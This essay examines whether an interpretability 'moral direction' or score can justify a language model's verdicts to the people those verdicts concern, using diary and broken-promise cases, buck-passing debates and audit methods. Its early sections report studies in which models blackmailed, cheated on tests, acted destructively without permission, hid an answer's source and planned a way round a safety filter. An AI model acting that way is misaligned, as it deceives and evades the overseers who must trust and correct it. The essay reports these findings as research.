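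Other directions changed the behaviour of Anthropic's model but clearly didn't give it reasons. Pushing it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions without permission, while pushing it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) derived directions for 171 emotions from stories written by an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs of a set of test scenarios, and pushing it towards desperation raised that rate. The push also made it cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical and gave no sign of desperation. Desperation explains these acts in the way that the teacher's sleepless night explains the harsh mark, as a cause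 but not a reason.

Features can sometimes help correct a misleading account too. In another episode, Mythos Preview had been told not to look up certain records, but a search it made for another purpose accidentally returned the answer. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then used the answer without saying where it came from. This timing suggests that the model found the answer by accident but concealed its source deliberately. A critic could not have made that distinction from the final answer alone.

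In practice, a feature's label is also a limited guide to its role. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to particular features. A feature that led to refusals in one version of a model may do something else in the next.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers's distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why a labelled feature falls short of a reason. Interpreting a system's concepts means finding out that it is using the concept of a cat or a bridge. Interpreting its propositional attitudes means finding out what it believes, wants or supposes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is large, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as belief or hope. Chalmers points out that if the concepts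 "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And if a system represents the proposition that some group is unsuccessful, that could be a belief, a goal or a supposition, with very different consequences.

Moral reasons need this structure because they usually concern who did what to whom. "Ann betrayed Ben" and "Ben betrayed Ann" involve the same three concepts, so a list of active features might be identical for both, yet Ann is to blame in one case and Ben in the other. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on a simple version of the problem. They trained probes to find the names and countries in a text, and another probe to match each name to its country, which let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." This works in a small artificial world with a few fixed relations. A moral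 version would need to cover relations such as promising, harming and consenting, as people ordinarily describe them.

The attitude is harder to find. When Anthropic used features to search its training records for trouble, it had to discard cases in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing a story whose character invoked it. So the presence of a feature for guilt is compatible with several states of the model:

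- It judges that what it is about to do is wrong.
- It expects that somebody else would disapprove.
- It is representing a character who feels guilty.
- It is behaving in a way that usually goes with guilt in the text it learned from.

Chalmers makes a related point about a sycophancy feature, which is active when a model flatters. People can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a trait of the model's behaviour rather than a thought the model has about it.

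Another of Anthropic's episodes shows why the model's attitude matters. A safety filter blocked a step that the model tried to take. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned another way to reach the same end. The filter caught this attempt too, and the model then gave up and did the task properly. Features for violating a policy and for secrecy were active as the model wrote the plan. But another of Anthropic's tools, a model trained to describe activations in words, described the plan as a legitimate way to do the task. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting round a check, but did not show that it regarded this as wrong. The describing tool can invent details, so its descriptions are weaker evidence than their fluency suggests.

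To have a reason not to do something, in the ordinary sense, a model would at least need to take it to be true that the act breaks a rule or harms someone, and to refrain because of that judgement. In the guilt episode, there is evidence that the model represented part of the concept of wrongness, but none that a judgement of wrongness led to what it did.

Chalmers proposes thought logging, a system that would record a model's most important attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the record might contain the goal of winning, the judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain move will win, and the goal of making that move. A further version, reason logging, would mark which earlier attitudes led to which later ones. Chalmers regards this as a long-term project and considers sparse autoencoders promising for it because they can find concepts that nobody specified in advance, but he thinks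 they are better suited to concepts than to whole propositions. A few features may represent propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature.

Chalmers argues that a loose notion of belief and goal is enough for logging, in reply to philosophers who would object that language models have no beliefs or goals. On this notion, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without crediting it with a mind. The reply seems right for explaining a verdict. If a model's verdict on the diary depends on a state that represents the sister as not having consented, that is useful to know whether or not the state counts as a belief.

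A model's written reasoning consists of propositions and attitudes toward them, but Chalmers notes that it often misstates what led to the answer. Features and written reasoning could therefore check each other. Suppose the chatbot writes that reading the diary was wrong because the sister had not agreed to it. A researcher could find features connected with consent and subtract their contribution. The stated reason would have some support if this softened the verdict but subtracting features for anger or family quarrels did not change it. She could also change the story so that the sister had agreed, then check that both the features and the verdict changed. Yu and colleagues did not test this, since they pushed ten features at once and measured attitudes. Anthropic's researchers came closer by changing a single feature and observing the model's behavior, but that behavior was a search for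 access rather than a verdict, and the feature's effect depended on how hard they pushed it.

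## Could the direction justify a verdict to the person it concerns?

Suppose researchers one day find a direction that represents right and wrong, works on new kinds of cases and guides a model's verdicts. The woman who read her sister's diary asks a chatbot built on this model whether she did wrong, and it says yes. When she asks why, the company that runs it sends her the score, −2.3, and explains that any act scoring below zero is classed as wrong. She now knows what caused the verdict, but she could fairly complain that nobody has told her what was wrong with reading the diary.

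### A verdict is not one more reason

Her complaint has support from an argument that Metz sets out in a thesis on reasons and traces to the particularist Dancy. Suppose three facts make it wrong to read the diary: the sister wrote it in private, she never agreed to share it, and finding out would hurt her. The verdict "wrong" is a judgement based on all the relevant reasons. If the verdict were itself a reason against reading the diary, it would be a fourth one, and the verdict would have been based on only three of the four. So the verdict is not a reason, and anyone who lists it beside the three facts counts those facts twice.

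Philosophers call this view buck-passing, because it holds that the facts behind a verdict provide the reasons, rather than the verdict itself. T. M. Scanlon made the view well known with an account of goodness, on which to call a restaurant good is to say that it has other properties, such as fresh food, that are reasons to eat there. He did not apply the view to wrongness. McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, point out that he took an act's wrongness to be a sufficient moral reason not to do it. Metz applies the view to wrongness too.

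The scoring machine calls an act wrong exactly when its score is below zero, so citing the score as the reason for the verdict only repeats the verdict. The score along a direction in the middle of a network is computed before the chatbot's answer, but if the direction really stands for wrongness, the score still amounts to a judgement that the act is wrong. Passing the content test therefore makes this problem worse. A direction that turned out to stand for breach of privacy would fail as a moral direction, but it would point the diary reader to an actual reason.

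Ulrike Heuer, in *Wrongness and reasons* (2010), maintains that this argument fails. As Metz reports, she denies that a reason has to affect the balance of reasons. A parent who must collect a child from school has an additional reason to go if she is looking forward to it, but she should go even without that reason. Metz replies that the additional reason still strengthens the case for going. The wrongness of reading the diary can't strengthen the case against reading it in this way, because the wrongness consists of that case.

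As a compromise, Mark Schroeder proposes that wrongness can be a reason without adding any weight of its own. His reason is that people often sensibly avoid an act because it is wrong, without reviewing the facts that make it so. Metz doubts that anything can count against an act to no degree, but he mentions a comparison that makes the idea easier to accept. A car has a weight, and nobody adds it to the weight of the car's parts.

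This compromise fits a reliable moral score quite well. A low score would be evidence that there are reasons against an act, much as an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is in trouble is evidence before she can say what is wrong. Someone with no time to think could reasonably act on it. But the score would count against the act only because of other facts, which it doesn't identify, so a person who doubted the verdict could check only how often the direction had been right before.

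### Darwall's reply

Darwall (2010), in *But It Would Be Wrong*, argues that an act's wrongness is a further reason against it, in addition to the features that make it wrong. Metz illustrates the underlying idea with a man standing on someone's foot. The victim could point out that this causes pain, which is a reason for the man to move. She could also demand that he get off her foot, which gives him a different kind of reason, one that depends on her authority to make the demand. Darwall thinks that moral obligations are demands that people legitimately make of one another. On his view, the reasons against reading the diary therefore include both wrong-making features, such as the breach of privacy, and disrespect for the authority behind a legitimate demand.

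Darwall tries to avoid the charge of double counting by holding that to call an act wrong is to say that people may fittingly blame whoever does it without an excuse. His account is buck-passing only about reasons for blame, which is an attitude, so wrongness can still be a reason for action. Dale Miller, in *Compunction, Buck-Passing, and Moral Reasons*, replies that the moral attitudes also include compunction, the unease that holds people back from doing wrong. Whatever makes compunction fitting is already a reason not to act, so the original objection returns. Metz adds an objection about motives. Someone who returns a borrowed £5 because she owes it seems perfectly conscientious, and it would be odd to think better of her for doing it to avoid deserving blame.

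Even so, Darwall (2017) is right that moral obligation is connected to accountability in a way that even weighty moral reasons are not. A man who could save five people by throwing himself in front of a runaway trolley has a very weighty reason to do it, but nobody may blame him if he doesn't. Calling an act wrong implies both that the reasons against it are strong and that others were entitled to demand something else.

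A moral direction could supply Darwall's further reason only if it tracked legitimate demands. Darwall says that the moral community whose demands count is an ideal, not any actual group of people, but a model learns from what actual writers condemned. If it learned from a society that forbade marriage between castes, a low score for a couple who married across castes would reflect that society's demand. The couple's objection would be that nobody had the right to make that demand.

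Darwall's reply also answers a different question from the diary reader's: why the wrongness of an act should matter to someone who already accepts that it is wrong. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, calls this the question "Why be moral?" and explains why it is hard to answer. Telling people to obey moral requirements because disobeying would be wrong is circular, and telling them that honesty will make them rich is more like offering a bribe. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, explains the kind of answer Scanlon wants by comparing morality with prudence. The reason to floss is to avoid gum disease, while the general reason to avoid imprudent acts is one's own well-being. Scanlon's general reason to avoid wrong acts is that people should be able to justify what they do to others on grounds those others could not reasonably reject.

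The diary reader's more basic question is why the act is wrong at all. Parfit quotes Scanlon as saying that the harm an act would cause may make it reasonable to reject a principle allowing the act, and so make the act wrong. McNaughton and Rawling think the step through principles is redundant, since the cruelty of torture is already a reason not to torture anyone. Both explanations start from the harm or cruelty of the act. A person who hears only that her act was wrong, or that it scored −2.3, hasn't been told what was harmful or cruel about it.

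### A promise broken to save a stranger

Ruth promises to drive her neighbour Omar to a job interview. On her way to his house she finds a stranger bleeding at the roadside and takes him to hospital, so Omar misses the interview. She describes this to a chatbot, which rates her action acceptable, with a score of 0.4. Because Omar bore the loss, he wants to know whether the promise counted, how much, and what would have changed the verdict.

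Promises complicate these questions. Metz argues that a promise gives people a reason to leave competing considerations out of their deliberation. If Ruth gets a better invitation for the same morning, she shouldn't weigh it against the drive she promised. Serious harm to her or somebody else can still outweigh the promise. Similarly, Darwall holds that an act can go against another person's right without being wrong, if there is a justification for it.

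The rescue might therefore have outweighed the promise, which would still count against what Ruth did. Or the emergency might have cancelled the promise, so that it no longer counted at all. In Metz's example of cancelling, a witness's testimony is a reason to believe what the witness says, but not once you learn that the witness was never at the scene. The verdict might also have little to do with the rescue and have come out as it did because Ruth told the story.

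Three invented models show how one score can hide these differences. In each, the score is the sum of a few contributions.

- In the outweighing model, the broken promise contributes −1.0 and the rescue 1.4.
- In the cancelling model, the rescue contributes 0.4, and the promise contributes nothing in an emergency but −1.0 otherwise.
- In the narrator model, the promise contributes −0.3, the rescue contributes nothing, and a story told by the person who acted gets an extra 0.7.

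The table gives each model's score for the original story and for three altered versions. If the stranger only wanted directions, helping him contributes 0.1 in the first two models.

| Story | Outweighing model | Cancelling model | Narrator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened, told by Ruth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The stranger only wanted directions | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| The promise mattered twice as much | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
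| Omar tells the story | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

All three models would give Ruth and Omar the same verdict and the same score, but how the two should react depends on the model. If the rescue outweighed the promise, Ruth probably owes Omar an apology and some help in arranging another interview. If the emergency cancelled the promise, she may owe him only an explanation. If the score depended on who told the story, neither of them has any reason to respect the verdict.

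Ruth can justify herself to Omar without any score by telling him that a man was bleeding and nobody else had stopped. Omar can dispute this, for example by pointing out that an ambulance was already there. He can also accept it and still object that she could have phoned him. These claims are all about what happened on the road, and a third neighbour could settle some of them.

### What the score is good for

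The table also shows how a score can be useful to someone other than Omar, such as an auditor. A single score doesn't distinguish the three models, but an auditor can soon tell them apart by running them on altered stories. Auditors want to know whether a system responds to things it should ignore, such as who tells a story, which does affect chatbots' verdicts. A proper test takes thousands of paired stories that differ in a name, an accent or a point of view, and scores are much easier to compare across that many pairs than paragraphs of advice.

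A score also shows influences too small to change a verdict. When the promise matters twice as much, the narrator model's score falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The verdict is still "acceptable", so anyone who recorded only verdicts would conclude that the promise made no difference. Such small influences may decide a case near the boundary.

However, auditors can do much of this without a direction, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "acceptable" and "wrong". The direction is most useful when the output is uninformative. Auditors can still compute a score when a chatbot replies only that the matter is complicated, or when a model does something dubious during a task and nobody has asked it for a verdict. The score can also conflict with the model's answer, as the readings of Shi's verdict probe often did. Auditors can use such conflicts to decide what to investigate, though the error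 may be in the probe.

Checks for consistency can find faults in simple systems too. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small network on choices between two groups of people in the path of an automated car. Its preference between the groups could depend on which group came first in the input. They corrected this by running every case in both orders:

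p = ½[σ(f(A, B)) + 1 − σ(f(B, A))]

Here f is the network's preference for the group listed second, σ turns that preference into a probability, and p is the final probability of sparing group B. If the network gives B a probability of 0.7 when B is listed second, and gives A 0.4 when A is listed second, the second run implies 0.6 for B, and p is the average, 0.65. Averaging makes the answers consistent, but it doesn't explain why the order mattered.

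Consistency is also far from enough to justify a verdict. A model that condemned every marriage between castes, regardless of the order of presentation or who told the story, would pass all these checks. An audit can give good reason to reject a verdict by showing that it rests on something it shouldn't. A clean audit removes some objections to the verdict but doesn't show what reasons, if any, support it.

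### People can't inspect their judgements either

Nobody can inspect the process in Ruth's head that led her to stop, and she may be mistaken about why she did. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that much human decision-making has serious problems of transparency. They argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be.

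In *Moral Orthoses*, Dorobantu and Wilks (2019) take a similar view of moral judgement in particular. They think the true explanations of human action are as opaque as much machine decision-making, and that people's accounts of their own motives may be self-serving. Courts and ordinary people nevertheless explain actions by motives and desires, and this works fairly well. Dorobantu and Wilks recall that in the 1960s Donald Michie, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, thought drivers would prefer a traffic light to a policeman directing traffic because the light was fair and transparent. That contrast no longer holds for machine learning systems, whose decisions are often as opaque as people's.

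Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to unexplained decisions by algorithms than by judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. This mistake may explain some of the discomfort with opaque machines.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the case made by Zerilli and colleagues in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise, which is the weak one. Telling a patient who wants a clean hospital that two hospitals are equally dirty does not answer the complaint. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double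 standard directly with two arguments, and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

We have at least two practical reasons to expect more of machines than of people. Song and Yeung observe in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* that a machine's moral failures are likely to be more systematic than a person's when developers deploy the same faulty program widely. A model with a clerk's prejudice mistreats everyone who consults it, not only the people at one desk. Greater transparency is also easier to get from a model. Researchers can give it Ruth's story a thousand times with small changes, and it need not remember the earlier versions, whereas a human judge would soon notice the repetition.

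No human judge has ever given a full account of the processing behind a verdict, so the comparison with people weakens the demand for one. But people do give each other reasons, not scores, and the demand for reasons remains. Ruth can tell Omar about the bleeding man, whereas a company that answers him with a score has given him no reason.

### What people can ask for

Legal and political writers have asked what an institution owes the people it decides against. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that the standard for human officials should still apply when they use AI to help them decide. Under that standard, the authority remains fully responsible for the decision, and the person affected can question it in ordinary language. A letter that meets it would probably also explain how to reapply, whom to contact and how to appeal. On this view, the duty to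 explain concerns the rationale for the decision, so requiring the algorithm itself to be transparent would miss the point.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh derives a right to explanation from people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves in institutions they can't easily leave. To do so, they need to know which rules led to a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. A city office might use a moral score to decide which applicants for hardship payments are to blame for their debts, and refuse to pay them. An applicant told "You scored −0.8 and the limit is zero" would know the rule, but not why the limit is fair. She also wouldn't know what in her conduct counted against her, so she couldn't correct a mistake about it.

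Jocelyn Maclure, another philosopher, argues that organisations that automate decisions should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify those that affect people's rights and opportunities. He bases this on Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that citizens owe each other reasons all of them could accept. To the objection that human minds are opaque too, he replies that societies don't rely on officials' insight into themselves, because courts and public bodies give written reasons and allow review and appeal. On this account, a score would have to be translated into reasons before an appeal body could use it.

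Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a limited right of this kind. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or for access to public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. On the Act's original timetable, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this type. Article 86 is outside that chapter but relies on it to define which systems are high-risk, so a postponement would make it unclear which decisions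 the article covers in the meantime. The article would not help Omar in any case, because a chatbot's opinion of his neighbour is not a decision about him with legal effects.

### Other ways to supply the reasons

The easiest way to get reasons from a model is to ask for them. A current chatbot will tell Omar that a life was at stake and that he can rearrange an interview. This is the right sort of answer, because he can check both claims and argue with the conclusion. If the claims are true and weighty enough, they justify what Ruth did even if they did not influence the model's verdict, just as a student's copying justifies a poor mark even if the teacher gave it out of spite.

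The stated reasons may still be a poor guide to how the model reached its judgment. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models are now old, but the more capable Mythos Preview also concealed the source of an answer in 2026. Unfaithful reasons matter most over many cases. If the narrator model cited the rescue to Omar when it had judged on some other basis, its reason might be sound, but it would mislead him about how the model would judge the next broken promise.

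Dorobantu and Wilks propose a separate program to do the explaining. They call it a moral orthosis, after the supports that doctors fit to injured limbs. It would accompany a person or a machine and offer ethical explanations of what either does. They accept that any behaviour has alternative explanations. An orthosis could help Ruth put her case well, but its explanations may be only a plausible summary of the model's verdicts unless somebody tests them against the model's behaviour on altered stories.

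Researchers could instead look for a separate direction for each consideration and measure how much each one counts. Let L be the log-odds of "acceptable" against "wrong", and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores for considerations such as a broken promise or a life saved. The simplest hypothesis is

L = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b

To estimate a weight such as w₁, researchers would raise s₁ by one unit, hold the other scores fixed and record the change in L. They would then test whether the formula predicts the verdicts on new stories. If it did, the company could give Omar the considerations and their weights, which would answer all three of his questions. The studies of separate moral directions have not measured such weights.

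The formula would also fail for the cancelling model, in which the promise counts for −1.0 in ordinary cases and for nothing in an emergency, so no fixed weight is right. Researchers would need to add a term for the two considerations together, such as w₁₂s₁s₂. Six considerations have 15 possible pairs, and a particularist will expect larger combinations to matter as well. Researchers could find out by experiment how far they would have to extend the formula before it predicted a model's verdicts well.

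Another option is to build a small model whose inputs already have names. Goel and colleagues trained a two-layer network with about 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom an automated car should spare. Each input gives a type of character (one of 23, including doctors, criminals and cats), how many of them there are and which group they belong to. The network matched people's choices in 77% of new scenarios.

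Because each input stands for a named character type, Goel and colleagues could estimate what each one contributes. They generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and measured how the presence of a character type in a group changed the probability that the network would spare that group, controlling for group size. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points and a baby in a stroller by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. They also gave every character type a fixed weight derived from the network's choices. Comparing the groups' total weights matched the network's decision 92.1% of the time, versus 77.7% for always predicting the more common outcome.

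That is close to a list of considerations with tested weights. The victim's family could be told exactly what counted, for example, "The car spared the other group partly because yours included a homeless person." That reason is appalling, and the family can say so, which they couldn't do if they had only a score. The network's transparency lets critics challenge a verdict but doesn't make it right. The network can also weigh only its named inputs, and none of them represents a promise, so it can't address Ruth's case.

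Goel and colleagues could not fully explain how even this small network works internally. They found that 45 of the 256 units in one part of the second layer strongly encoded the comparison of total weights. Switching these units off reduced the network's agreement with the simple rule only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the comparison must happen elsewhere or in more than one place.

Hybrids go furthest in supplying reasons, since people write their rules down in advance. In the hybrid that Song and Yeung propose, the written rules can come from rival theories that rely on different information. Suppose a system must choose between two treatments when the odds are unknown. The first is worth either 10 or −1 to the patient, and the second either 2 or 1. Under maximin, a rule associated with Rawls, the system chooses the second because its worst outcome is better. The economist John Harsanyi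 preferred to treat unknown odds as equal. Under that rule, the system chooses the first, which averages 4.5 against 1.5. A patient can learn which rule the system applied and object that it was too cautious or too reckless for her case.

Song and Yeung criticise systems in which the duties are written down but their ranking is learned from data. They object that nobody knows the parameters that fix the ranking, and that the ranking may carry ordinary people's prejudices. Their example is the Andersons' work, but the criticism doesn't fit the Andersons' medical program, whose learned rule can be stated in one sentence. It would fit a neural network that learned to rank the same duties. Song and Yeung's own hybrid would still rely on a network to decide whether Ruth had made a firm promise or a vague offer.

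### How much is enough?

Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, propose that the amount of insight people should require depends on the kind of machine. They rank the options from easiest to hardest to build, starting with black boxes without explanations. The second level is black boxes with explanations that another model supplies afterwards, and the third is systems whose learning process people understand formally. The highest level is systems that give an intuitive, step-by-step explanation for each major decision.

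Their minimum requirements get stricter as a machine's scale and purpose grow. A black box can be acceptable for a narrow task if its explanations or decision steps are consistent across the important groups of people in its data. Any single-purpose system should come with guarantees about its behaviour, such as logical rules or limits on probabilities. A general-purpose system should also produce explanations during processing or allow step-by-step inspection for the task at hand. They want designers to keep a system's moral objectives as separate as possible from its performance objectives, and advise against purely bottom-up moral agents, which may learn improper principles and apply them in unfamiliar surroundings.

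Vijayaraghavan and Badea stress that their evidence for these rules is limited. People already consult language models, which are largely bottom-up, on all sorts of moral questions. A chatbot falls into their most demanding class because it has a general purpose and very many users. A moral direction would meet part of the requirement by exposing one step between the question and the verdict. Vijayaraghavan and Badea place more hope in written reasoning, which ordinary users can follow, but the experiments with hints show why that reasoning needs testing before anyone relies on it.

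Their levels also don't measure what Omar needs, because they rank systems by how difficult it is to make them interpretable. A system can reach a high level and still have bad reasons. For example, the Moral Machine network is far easier to inspect than any chatbot, but it counts homelessness against people.

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without engaging in it, so good answers and explanations are not enough to establish competence. Testers also need to change the considerations and check how the model's verdicts change.

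The altered versions of Ruth's story are a small test of this kind. A competent judge should condemn her if the stranger only wanted directions, and should give the same verdict whether she or Omar tells the story, provided the facts are the same. The narrator model fails both tests. The outweighing and cancelling models pass, and their verdicts differ only on whether a weightier promise should have kept Ruth on the road, which thoughtful people also disagree about. A moral direction would help testers see how close each model's verdict came to changing, and the considerations they should mention to Omar are the ones they varied.
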